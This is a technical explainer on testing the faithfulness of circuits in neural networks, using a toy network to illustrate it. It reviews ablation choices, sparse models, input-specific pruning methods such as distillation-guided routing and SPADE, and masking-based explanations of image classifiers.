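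Averaging separate scores can also hide a failure, as in the toy model when we set switched-off parts to zero instead of their mean. Q and R average 0, so P running alone still outputs 1 for u = +1 and −1 for u = −1, twice the right size. But the baseline changes, because y is −3 for every input when all the parts are set to zero.

For u = +1, P alone now scores (1 + 3)/(0.5 + 3), or 114%. For u = −1, the right answer's margin is −y, so the baseline is 3 and the score is (1 − 3)/(0.5 − 3), or 80%. The average is 97%, which seems nearly perfect even though the circuit doubles the output on both inputs. Averaging the numerators and denominators before dividing gives 200%.

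### Six choices behind a score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher has to make before switching anything off:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads, neurons |
| What to switch off | A part's whole output, one connection between two parts, or one path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, resampled value |
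| Positions in the text | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered input |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that had made the same six choices. The measure of success is a further choice.

Switching off connections, rather than whole parts, tests whether an account has the connections right. In the toy, suppose someone reports that P and Q both feed the output but overlooks that Q gets its signal from P. Leaving P and Q on gives a score of 100%, because the overlooked connection still works. If we instead switch off every connection that the account omits, Q receives P's mean of 3 and outputs 0, so y is 1 and the score is 200%.

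For a similar reason, the score depends on whether we restore a part's output or switch off everything else. In a run with u = −1, y is −0.5. If we replace P's output with its value for u = +1, Q recalculates its output from the new value and y becomes 0.5. P then appears to restore 100% of the behaviour, whereas it scored 200% when we switched off everything else. As Miller and colleagues point out, restoring a signal lets it travel through connections that are not in the circuit.

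Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, but they tested it by switching off whole heads. When Miller and colleagues switched off connections instead, the scores rose substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with connections at the specified positions, had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues call this concerning. One would expect such a score if the circuit left out connections that normally weaken the model's preference for the right name.

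Other changes to the method affected the scores. Replacing values with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means, though the difference was statistically clear only when whole heads were switched off. Scores fell when the test ignored the positions that the circuit specified. They rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean and were higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first.

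A second case was a circuit that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had found in a four-layer model that completes descriptions of Python functions. When Miller and colleagues switched off connections, the circuit scored much better if they replaced the connections' values with means than with resampled values. Its low scores at the specified positions suggested that much of its computation happened at other positions.

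The largest change came in a third case, a circuit for recalling whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found it in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. When everything was replaced with means, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. With resampled values, it was right 0% of the time, both when everything was replaced and when only the circuit was left running.

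The score was zero because the resampled values always came from an athlete who played a different sport. They removed information about the right answer and also gave the model evidence for a wrong one, which the circuit could not overcome. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the earlier work, because Nanda and colleagues were trying to find where the model looks up the fact and did not claim to have found the whole circuit.

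Nobody knows the true circuits of these trained models, so Miller and colleagues also used two tiny networks that a program called Tracr had built from written algorithms. At each position, one of them outputs the share of the characters so far that are "x". Its first connection to an attention head carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit if researchers test it by zeroing, which destroys that information, but can be left out if they test it by resampling, which preserves it.

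An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on these networks and reported that none recovered the circuit fully. It searched using resampling but judged the results against the list of connections needed under zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used the list for resampling instead and made all three methods work on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

A set of prompts therefore does not define a single best circuit. For the missing-name task, Miller and colleagues suggest replacing the activations of switched-off parts with zero if the circuit should include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and with their mean if it should cover only how the model selects which name. A faithfulness score is still useful for comparing circuits under identical conditions, but comparing an 87% from one paper with a 95% from another is much riskier.

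### Models trained to have few connections

A more recent approach changes the model so that its circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each stage of the model's computation.

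They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a number that determined whether it was on or off. A node here is small, such as one neuron or one entry in a head's query. An algorithm adjusted these numbers to lower a weighted sum of the loss on the task and the count of nodes still on. Nodes that were off output their mean over the model's ordinary training text. The same nodes were on for every prompt in a task and at every position in the prompt.

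The algorithm looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

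Gao and colleagues also switched off the circuits and left everything else running, which severely damaged performance on the tasks. Another check seems more convincing because it involved no switching off. In the circuit for closing nested lists, a head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. This suggests that the signal should become too weak in a long list, and the unmodified model did start to close long nested lists wrongly. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also misled the model, as expected from the circuit. The long lists even caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

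Gao and colleagues rescaled and shifted the pruned models' logits before measuring the loss, because these models often gave badly calibrated probabilities. They say it is unclear whether this is principled. When P runs alone in the toy, halving its output would reduce its score from 200% to 100%, even though Q is still missing.

They did something similar by hand in the circuit for nested lists. One attention layer seemed to amplify a signal from an earlier layer, so they removed the later layer and strengthened the earlier signal to compensate. To check that the later layer was redundant, they replaced its output on that channel with a linear function of the earlier signal. On ordinary text, this raised the model's loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they zeroed the channel. This is good evidence that the layer does little more than amplify, but a full account of the computation should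 still include the amplification.

### Objections to mean ablation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, the stricter test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. They repeat three objections that Chan and colleagues raised to replacing parts with their means. The replacement can put the model into states it never normally reaches, affect the measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model depends on.

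Their reply to the first objection is that unusual states matter only if the circuit depends on the parts that are supposed to be irrelevant, and that even then they should harm performance much more often than they help. Their reply to the second is that unpredictable effects probably make the scores noisier and worse on average, and so are unlikely to make a model seem more interpretable than it is. They answer the third by pointing out that switching off the circuit destroys performance, which makes it less likely, though not impossible, that they have missed something major.

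Even if unusual states usually do harm, the pruning algorithm may find exceptions, because it doesn't choose a circuit at random. It searches an enormous number of combinations for those with a low loss, so if a few combinations of constants happen to help, it is likely to select them. We also learn nothing about Q from the check on the third objection, because switching off P reduces the toy's output to 0 whether or not the account mentions Q.

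Gao and colleagues give a good reason for preferring mean activations to counterfactual values from paired prompts. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them doesn't disturb the part of the circuit that carries the name. This made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. Replacing activations with their mean over ordinary code removes the name, so the circuit has to include the parts that carry it.

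The paper also reports early experiments with a stricter test, in which any node outside the circuit could take any value it had produced on ordinary text, instead of just its mean. This test was much harder to pass than mean ablation, even without the further demands of causal scrubbing.

The toy example suggests one reason. With P on and Q at its mean, the output for u = +1 is always 1. If Q instead takes its value from one of the two inputs at random, the output is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 1.5. Replacing Q with a constant hides how sensitive the output is to Q. Rescaling can correct the resulting constant error, but not the variation that random values cause. Gao and colleagues say that the loss of faithfulness from using means is "not so bad", but the difficulty of the stricter test is reason to suspect that some of the omitted nodes matter.

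A replication posted in February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but reported evidence that the circuits do not match the models' actual computations. The method is also hard to apply to large models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

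### Circuits for single predictions

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Its five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer, but only the eight most active in each layer can contribute at any position. Since nearly all neurons output zero at any position, zero is a more natural replacement value here than in most models.

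In one experiment, researchers looked for circuits that each explain a single prediction. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98.3%. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and added them to the circuit until the circuit alone gave "eat" at least 95% of its original probability. This took 11 neurons. Switching off those 11 left about 20% of the original probability, whereas switching off 11 random neurons left 99.8%.

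Korznikov and colleagues found circuits of 50 neurons or fewer that reached the 95% threshold for 15 of 16 prompts, with a median size of 12 neurons. For four of the 15, though, more than half of the original probability remained when they removed the circuit. The most extreme case was "She brushed her hair and looked in the", which the model completes with "mirror". Three neurons on their own gave 96.1% of the original probability, but removing them left 90.5% of it. Removing a circuit of 20 neurons still left 62.5%.

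Three neurons may be enough to produce "mirror", but as Korznikov and colleagues infer, other pathways clearly support the word too. Someone who looked only at the faithfulness score would rank this circuit among the best of the 16, because it is the smallest to reach the threshold.

They also score differently from the formula at the start of this section, dividing the circuit's probability by the full model's without subtracting a baseline. This makes high scores easier to reach when the model is confident. In the "eat" example, the circuit scores 95.6% and gives "eat" a probability of about 94%. In log-odds, the full model favours "eat" over everything else by about 4.1 and the circuit by about 2.7, only two-thirds as much.

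Using probabilities can also hide scores above 100%. If the full model gives a word a probability of 99.9%, no circuit can score noticeably above 100%. Higher scores are possible when the probability is lower. For "The cat saw a mouse and started to", the full model gives "chase" a probability of 81.5%, and a circuit of 20 neurons scored 111%. Eight of the 16 circuits of this size scored above 100%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to omitted neurons that on balance suppress the right word.

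The search used each prompt both to choose the neurons and to score them. It stopped once the score reached 95%, so the score is weak evidence for the circuit. The number of neurons needed and the result of removing them are more informative.

### Small circuits in an ordinary model

Arora and colleagues found small circuits without training a special model. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like", not "likes". They measured the logit difference between the two verb forms.

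They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then scored the circuits on 40 other pairs, replacing the switched-off neurons' activations with their means. They ranked the neurons by a fast estimate of each one's effect on the logit difference. The estimate treats the model's curved functions as straight lines around the current input, so one backward pass covers every neuron. They scored the circuits by running the original model, without this approximation.

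About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, averaged over the four sentence types. The scores use each neuron's activation just before the final matrix multiplication in its MLP block. Earlier work had measured the block's output after that multiplication, which mixes the neurons together. Measuring before it instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score alone, because the behaviour also disappeared without the circuit, and the test sentences were new. But the tests cover only a narrow choice between two verb forms. The circuits also consist only of MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running in every test, including the baseline, and the 200 neurons are enough only when the heads are running too.

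Arora and colleagues got lower faithfulness scores when they tested connections as well as neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they kept about a tenth of the candidate connections and scored just over 80%, whereas a set of neurons alone can match the model almost perfectly on the same task.

To find out what individual neurons do, the researchers used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They identified 257 neurons that mattered for this question in the chat version of the model, then sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The exception was the group for the general idea of a state, which is also part of the proposed chain of reasoning.

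## Choosing which parts to switch off for each input

A circuit found from many prompts may fit them only on average. Choosing the parts separately for each input avoids this, but then the circuit has to match only one output, and quite different sets of parts can do that, including sets the network did not use.

Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Many neurons in a classifier, like R in the toy network, output zero unless their input crosses a threshold, so a lot of them are inactive on any one picture.

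### The smallest set that keeps the output

The usual objective comes from pruning, the practice of removing parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Each neuron i gets a mask value mᵢ that multiplies its activation aᵢ, so 1 leaves the neuron on and 0 replaces its output with zero. For an input x, the task is to

minimise L(f(x), f(x; m)), with at most κ of the mask values equal to 1

Here f(x) is the network's normal output, f(x; m) is its output under the mask, and L measures the difference between them. The objective compares only final outputs and does not account for what the neurons did in the unmodified run.

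A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ possible masks, too many to try. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) instead estimated each neuron's effect separately as |aᵢ × ∂f/∂aᵢ|, the absolute value of its activation times the rate at which the output changes with that activation. They then zeroed the neurons with the lowest scores. They could zero about half the neurons without changing the output, presumably because many of them were already at zero.

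They wanted a map of the pixels that mattered, so they measured how sensitive the pruned network's output was to each pixel. They point out that this map doesn't reflect the original network's local sensitivity, and they consider this an advantage because the original network's map highlights a lot of irrelevant background.

Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, a 2018 paper by a different group from the one that studied the missing-name task, replaced the on-off mask with adjustable gates. They worked with channels, groups of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in the picture. Each channel k gets a gate λₖ that multiplies its output, and their method, distillation-guided routing, looks for gates that

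minimise L(f(x), f(x; λ)) + 0.05 × Σλₖ, with every λₖ at least 0

The second term pushes the gates towards zero. The search runs as follows:

1. Set every gate to 1 and record the full network's predicted probabilities.
2. Adjust the gates 30 times by gradient descent, keeping them between 0 and 10.
3. Among the gate settings that leave the top prediction unchanged, keep the one with the lowest loss.
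4. If no setting qualifies, put all the gates back to 1.

The search never uses the correct label, so it tries to reproduce the network's prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

On 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the method kept an average of 13.5% of the channels in a classifier called VGG-16. Two simpler methods, which pruned by the size of the weights or activations, kept about 89%. The gated network had the same accuracy as the full network, 70.79%, but the third step guarantees that. Wang, Su and colleagues also switched off the selected channels in the full network. Switching off the 1% of them with the largest gates, which is 0.13% of all channels, reduced accuracy by 33.84%, and switching off all the selected channels reduced it almost to zero.

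These results are good evidence that the selected channels include some that the network needs. They are weaker evidence about how the network combines them, partly because a gate can change a channel's strength. Wang, Su and colleagues allowed gates above 1 so that the remaining channels could compensate for the missing ones. In the toy network with u = +1, a gate of 0.875 on P reduces P's output from 4 to 3.5. With Q and R off, y is then 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, the same as its normal value. No other setting that gives 0.5 has a smaller sum of gates, so the objective favours an account in which Q does nothing, even though Q halves the signal in the real network.

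### Neurons that become active only after pruning

On-off masks can also select parts that did nothing in the unmodified run. With u = +1 and zero as the replacement value, the toy gives:

| Parts left on | p | q | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P and Q | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q and R | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| P and R | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
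| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Two pairs of parts reproduce the output exactly, and no single part does. P and Q produce it in the unmodified network, while Q and R produce it only because zeroing P activates R. Both pairs have the same size and zero loss, so the pruning objective scores them equally.

Running Q and R on u = −1 would reveal the mistake, but a method that chooses a new set for every input doesn't require testing this set on any other input.

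Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that real classifiers have the same problem. Pruning an active neuron changes the input to later neurons and can push some that output zero on the original picture above their thresholds. These neurons may then help restore the output. Khakzar and colleagues call a set that contains such neurons an artificial construct, because it doesn't reflect how the network encoded the picture.

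To show how far this can go, they wrote a deliberately perverse pruning algorithm:

1. Start with every neuron on.
2. Score each neuron by |aᵢ × ∂f/∂aᵢ|.
3. Remove the neuron with the lowest score, but skip any whose score is zero.
4. Calculate the scores again and repeat until only the desired number of neurons remains.

This algorithm keeps inactive neurons while it removes active ones, which gives the inactive ones more and more chances to become active. An ordinary algorithm would remove the inactive neurons first, because they score zero.

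Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons it selected had been inactive in the unmodified network. This shows that an algorithm can solve the pruning objective while choosing mostly neurons that played no part in the original run. The 69% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary pruning goes wrong, because they designed the algorithm to fail.

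The result for distillation-guided routing matters more in practice, because researchers proposed this method as a way to explain networks. About 8% of the neurons it selected had been inactive. The share was higher when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1 instead of at 1. The original paper does not discuss the effect of its choice of starting values.

The toy example suggests why the starting point matters. As long as P's gate is above 0.25, p stays above 1 and R is inactive. R's gate then has no effect on the output, so only the penalty affects it, pushing it towards zero. If the gates start at random, P's gate begins below 0.25 a quarter of the time. In those cases R is active from the first step, and the search may end in a solution that relies on R.

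Even an 8% error might not be small, because the figure is a share of neurons and doesn't measure their effects. In the toy example, when P is off, R alone changes y from −1.5 to 0.5.

Khakzar and colleagues also looked at what the selected neurons respond to. They kept 2% of the neurons and generated a picture to maximise the output for the predicted class. For a photograph of figs, the picture was recognisable as figs when they had chosen the neurons by a different method, described below. When they had used the pruning objective, the picture looked like noise, except when distillation-guided routing started with all gates at 1. These results fit the measured shares, but they depend on people judging the pictures.

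A stricter approach learns a mask for each input but also requires the output to be preserved under other combinations of removals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to small pieces of weight matrices.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose scoring neurons by how much they contributed to the original output and keeping those with the highest scores. Their first measure is |aᵢ × ∂f/∂aᵢ|, calculated only once, in the unmodified network. For the second, called integrated gradients, they gradually raise a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and add up the resulting changes in the output, using 50 steps to approximate the total.

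The second measure approximates the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in the network's output when the neuron is added to each possible group of other neurons in its layer. An inactive neuron always gets a value of zero, because its output is already zero, so switching it off changes nothing.

In this proof, the rest of the network keeps its original values. If the groups could also leave out neurons from earlier layers, R could receive credit, because R changes y by 2 when P is off. Restricting the comparison to one layer means the measure reflects what happened in the unmodified run.

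For u = +1, the first measure picks the right parts of the toy:

- P scores 4 × 0.5 = 2
- Q scores |−0.5 × 1| = 0.5
- R scores 0 × 2 = 0

Khakzar and colleagues present this measure as a way to approximate the effect of zeroing each neuron with less computation. But in this example, zeroing P would make P look irrelevant. The approximation does better because it uses the rate of change at p = 4, where R is inactive.

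Integrated gradients fails on P for the same reason that zeroing does. As p rises from 0 to 1, y falls by 1.5 because R is shutting down, and as p rises from 1 to 4, y rises by 1.5, so the changes sum to 0. The toy example is an unfavourable case, though, because Khakzar and colleagues assume that zero activation means a feature is absent from the picture. This is reasonable for many neurons in a classifier but not for P, whose resting level is 3.

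Neither measure can select an inactive neuron, so the absence of such neurons from the resulting sets follows from the definitions and is not an experimental finding. Both measures can therefore miss neurons whose inactivity carries information. For example, a neuron might output 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and a later layer might subtract that output from the score for "dog". On a picture of a dog, the score is high partly because the neuron outputs 0, but both measures give the neuron a score of zero. Contribution scores are better suited to claims about which neurons pushed the output up or down from a baseline of zero.

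Once they have selected the neurons, Khakzar and colleagues fix all the others at their original activations instead of zeroing them. This prevents inactive neurons from becoming active on this picture. The output stays the same whichever neurons they select, so it can't be used to test the selection. The sensitivity to each pixel does change, because an altered pixel can now affect the output only through the selected neurons. If all of those are active, the simplified network is exactly linear for small enough changes to the picture, so its sensitivities are constant within that range.

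They tested the resulting pixel maps by removing the least important pixels first and measuring the change in the full network's output, where a smaller change is better. On ImageNet the average change was 0.010 for maps based on neurons with either of their two measures, compared with 0.043 and 0.041 when they applied the measures directly to pixels. They also removed the most important pixels and retrained the network on the altered pictures. Accuracy fell more when they used the maps based on neurons, so those maps did better in this test too. These results are good reasons to trust the maps, but they support the choice of neurons only indirectly, since a different set of neurons could highlight the same part of a picture.

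### Pruning a network before explaining it

*SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and Alistarh, 2023) prunes a network before applying other explanation methods. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes pictures of "what this neuron looks for" hard to read. SPADE removes the connections that don't matter for one chosen input image, then passes the reduced network to the explanation method.

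It first makes a batch of altered copies of the picture by cropping it, changing its colours and covering random patches. It runs the batch through the unmodified network and records the input Xᵢ and output Yᵢ of every layer i. For each layer it then looks for a weight matrix W with many zeros that

minimises ‖WXᵢ − Yᵢ‖²

This is a safer objective than matching only the final output, because every layer has to reproduce its normal activations. In the toy example, Q and R could not replace P and Q, because P would still have to output about 4. But small errors can accumulate from one layer to the next. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, the pruned and original networks made the same prediction 96.5% of the time, after an adjustment to the pruned network's normalisation layers.

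Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested whether SPADE improved explanations by using pictures for which they knew which pixels should matter. They trained ResNet-50 to give a particular wrong class whenever a certain emoji appeared in a picture, so a good map of important pixels should highlight the emoji. Their main score is the chance that a pixel inside the emoji ranks above one outside it. SPADE raised the average score across ten explanation methods and 140 pictures from 90.09% to 95.78%, and every method improved. The most important pixel fell inside the emoji 87.22% of the time with SPADE and 81.41% without it, though three of the ten methods got worse on this measure.

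SPADE may explain the pruned network rather than the original. Suppose the original network relied mostly on the emoji and slightly on the background. If pruning removed the connections that carry the background, the map would match the emoji better and score higher while describing the original network less accurately. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also chose how heavily to prune each layer by maximising this score on 100 other pictures, separately for each explanation method. The gain therefore shows that pruning can focus a map on a known cause, but not that the original network used the surviving connections. Agreement on 96.5% of predictions doesn't show this either, as the toy's two matching pairs illustrate.

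Their study with 24 volunteers is a better answer to the worry. Each task used a photograph that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified, with one region marked as evidence for the correct class and another for the predicted class. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found these regions using the unpruned network. The volunteers saw a generated picture of what one class neuron looks for and had to say which region would activate that neuron:

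| Answer | Without SPADE | With SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct region | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Wrong region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Undecided | 22.9% | 12.6% |

Pictures generated from the pruned network evidently helped people reach conclusions that also held for the original network. Most of the improvement came from volunteers who would otherwise have been undecided, while wrong answers fell by only 2.6 percentage points. The "correct" region was itself the output of another explanation method, so the study measures agreement between two methods, one of which was applied to the original network.

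SPADE is also slow. Preparing ResNet-50 for one picture took 41 minutes on a single graphics card.

### Hiding part of a picture inside the network

Another group of methods explains a classification by covering parts of the picture and checking whether the predicted class stays the same. These methods have to fill the covered area with something, and the choice of fill can matter as much as the choice of replacement value for a neuron. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a platypus photograph. With four different fill colours, the smallest set of pixels that still produced "platypus" contained no part of the animal.

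Their alternative leaves the picture alone and switches off the activations that correspond to the hidden area. The version for convolutional networks, in which each neuron looks at a small window of the layer below, takes a picture and a mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones. Then, at each convolutional layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the layer normally.
2. For every position in the layer's output, calculate the share of its window that is visible.
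3. Set the new mask to 1 where the share is above a threshold τ, and to 0 elsewhere.
4. Before the next convolution, multiply the activations by the new mask.

Chanchal and colleagues prove that when nothing is hidden, the modified network gives exactly the same output as the original for every picture. An older method, LayerMask, doesn't guarantee even this. But the theorem covers only the case where nothing is hidden, so it doesn't establish whether the network, when an area is hidden, behaves as it would if that area carried no information.

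Multiplying by the mask still replaces activations with a specific value, zero. Zero is a common activation in many image classifiers, so this is probably a milder change than covering part of the picture with a block of solid colour, but a large region in which every channel is zero may still be unusual.

The other problem, which Chanchal and colleagues call leakage, occurs where a window covers both hidden and visible positions. The neuron's output then mixes the two, and no threshold τ can separate them. Chanchal and colleagues set τ to 0 in all their experiments, so a position stays on if any part of its window is visible. If only the middle position in a row of five is visible, the mask starts as 0 0 1 0 0, becomes 0 1 1 1 0 after one layer with windows three positions wide, and becomes 1 1 1 1 1 after two. A higher τ would limit this spread but would also switch off positions that depend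 partly on visible pixels.

Researchers tested Activation-Deactivation on three classifiers and three collections of pictures, with 150 pictures from each collection. For every picture, they found a minimal set of pixels that kept the classification, pasted those pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds, and counted how often the classifier still gave the same class. On average, sets found with Activation-Deactivation were 30–40% more robust than those found with other methods. They also worked up to 22% better in other classifiers.

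Every pixel of the new picture in the pasting test is visible, so by the theorem the result also applies to the original network. But when the background was a photograph of something else, only about 20% of the classifications stayed the same, even for pixel sets that had kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence.

Success in other classifiers is weaker evidence of faithfulness. If one network recognises a platypus by the river bank behind it, a faithful explanation should highlight the river bank, even if no other network uses it. The pixel sets from the colour fills overlapped much more with one another than with those from Activation-Deactivation, so the choice of method affects the explanation, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

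### Networks that learn to choose their own parts

All the methods so far choose parts of a network that has finished training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models together with gates that choose which parts stay on for each input. They hoped this would make the models easier to interpret.

In each layer, extra weights calculate a relevance score xᵢ for every neuron and attention unit, and the gate keeps the k units with the highest scores. The difficulty is that a hard cut-off gives training nothing to work with, because a small change in a score usually changes nothing at all. So the model uses the hard cut-off when it calculates an output and a smooth substitute when it works out how to adjust the weights. With x₍ₖ₎ for the k-th highest score, the substitute is

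γ = (x₍ₖ₎ + x₍ₖ₊₁₎) / 2

T = x₍ₖ₎ − x₍ₖ₊₁₎

wᵢ = exp((xᵢ − γ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((xⱼ − γ)/T)

The threshold γ is halfway between the lowest score among the units that stay on and the highest score among those switched off, and T is the gap between these two scores. For example, if the scores are 5, 3, 2 and 0 and k is 2, then γ is 2.5 and T is 1. The hard gate gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, while the smooth weights are about 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.01.

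The threshold γ has no effect in this formula, because subtracting it from every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. Only T matters, and it always makes the weight of the last unit kept e times (about 2.7 times) that of the first unit dropped.

During training, the model carries two streams of activations through its layers. In the clean stream every unit is on, and in the ablated stream only the selected ones are. Each stream produces its own prediction of the next token, and training minimises the sum of the two losses:

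total loss = loss of the clean stream + loss of the ablated stream

Training adjusts the ordinary weights and the gates together. In the "local" version, each layer selects its units based on the information available at that point. In the "global" version, a first pass through the whole model selects the units for all layers, and a second pass uses them.

Ferrao and colleagues trained eight-layer models with about 3 million weights on simple children's stories. In each model, they used an automatic search to find a circuit for the missing-name task and counted the circuit's connections, or edges. They also measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

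| Model | k | Circuit edges | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | – | 79 | 5.73 | – |
| Global | 8 | 70 | 6.97 | 21.6% |
| Local | 8 | 36 | 6.47 | 12.9% |
| Global | 4 | 41 | 6.73 | 17.5% |
| Local | 4 | 30 | 6.58 | 14.8% |
| Global | 2 | 30 | 6.66 | 16.2% |
| Local | 2 | 54 | 6.55 | 14.3% |
| Global | 1 | 38 | 6.49 | 13.3% |
| Local | 1 | 36 | 6.58 | 14.8% |

All the models trained with gates had smaller circuits, and the smallest had 30 edges instead of 79. But keeping fewer units didn't steadily shrink the circuit. In the local models, the number of edges went from 36 to 30 to 54 and back to 36 as k fell from 8 to 1. The paper says that perplexity rose by no more than 20%, but the rise from 5.73 to 6.97 in its own results is 21.6%.

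The search dropped every connection whose effect was below a cut-off, and the cut-off was the same for all models. A circuit may therefore be smaller because the model concentrates the task in fewer connections, or because individual effects are weaker in a model that predicts less well. However, other measures suggest that the units are more specialised. For example, descriptions of individual neurons written by a language model predicted the neurons' activations slightly better in the one gated model tested this way, with an average score of 0.46 against 0.41.

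Ferrao and colleagues remove the gates after training, so the finished model runs like the clean stream, with every unit on. The gates' choices during training are therefore not evidence of what the finished model uses. Suppose the toy network were trained this way and the gate kept only P. Both streams could do well in training, because P alone gets the sign right. But the gate's choices would leave out Q, which the finished network uses on every input.

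In Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model from the previous section, by contrast, the limit of eight active neurons per layer still applies when people use the model, so a neuron that the limit silences contributes nothing to the output at that position. For a self-ablating transformer, the circuit search is more relevant than the gates because researchers run it on the trained model.

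## Testing all combinations of the parts called unimportant

When researchers prune a network for one input, they usually check the output only with every omitted part switched off. In the toy network, Q and R pass that check for u = +1 even though R does nothing in the ordinary run. A stricter rule would catch this mistake: switching off any selection of the parts said not to matter on that input, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

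To state the rule exactly, give every part i a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. Let S be the set of parts that an account calls important on an input x. The account passes if

f(x; m) ≈ f(x) for every mask m that has mᵢ = 1 for all parts in S

The parts outside S can be on, off or anywhere in between, in any combination. Ordinary pruning tests only the combination in which they are all off.

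### Two parts that cancel

Imagine a network whose output is 2 plus the contributions of two further parts, which on this input are +3 and −3:

| Parts switched off | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Both | 2 |
| Only the part that contributes +3 | −1 |
| Only the part that contributes −3 | 5 |

Removing both parts at once changes nothing, so a pruning method would drop them. But both were active in the ordinary run, and removing either one alone would have changed the output, so the stricter rule counts both as important.

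Deleting two parts that cancel each other out is safe if the goal is only a smaller network for this input. But an explanation of how the network reached its answer has to include both parts, partly because they may not cancel on the next input.

With n omitted parts, there are 2ⁿ possible on/off combinations, which is more than a million for 20 parts. If parts can also be partly switched off, the number of combinations is infinite.

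### Why partial settings matter

In the toy network with u = +1, the true account is that P and Q matter and R does not. The false account is that Q and R matter and P does not. Switching parts fully on or off can't tell the two accounts apart on this input, because each omits a single part, and the output is 0.5 whether that part is on or off. Partial settings of P do separate them:

| Mask on P | p | q | r | y |
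|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

At a quarter of P's normal output, y is −1, so the false account fails. The true account holds at every setting of R, because R outputs 0 and any fraction of 0 is 0.

The false account passed the original check only because zero happened to be a misleading replacement value for P. Trying many settings partly protects against a single unlucky choice.

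A value of p = 1 never occurs in an ordinary run. In a larger network, such a value might set off a reaction unrelated to the normal computation, so an account could fail the test even if it includes every part that matters in ordinary runs. Following the rule is therefore more likely to produce a list with too many parts than one with too few.

### Splitting a model's weights into pieces

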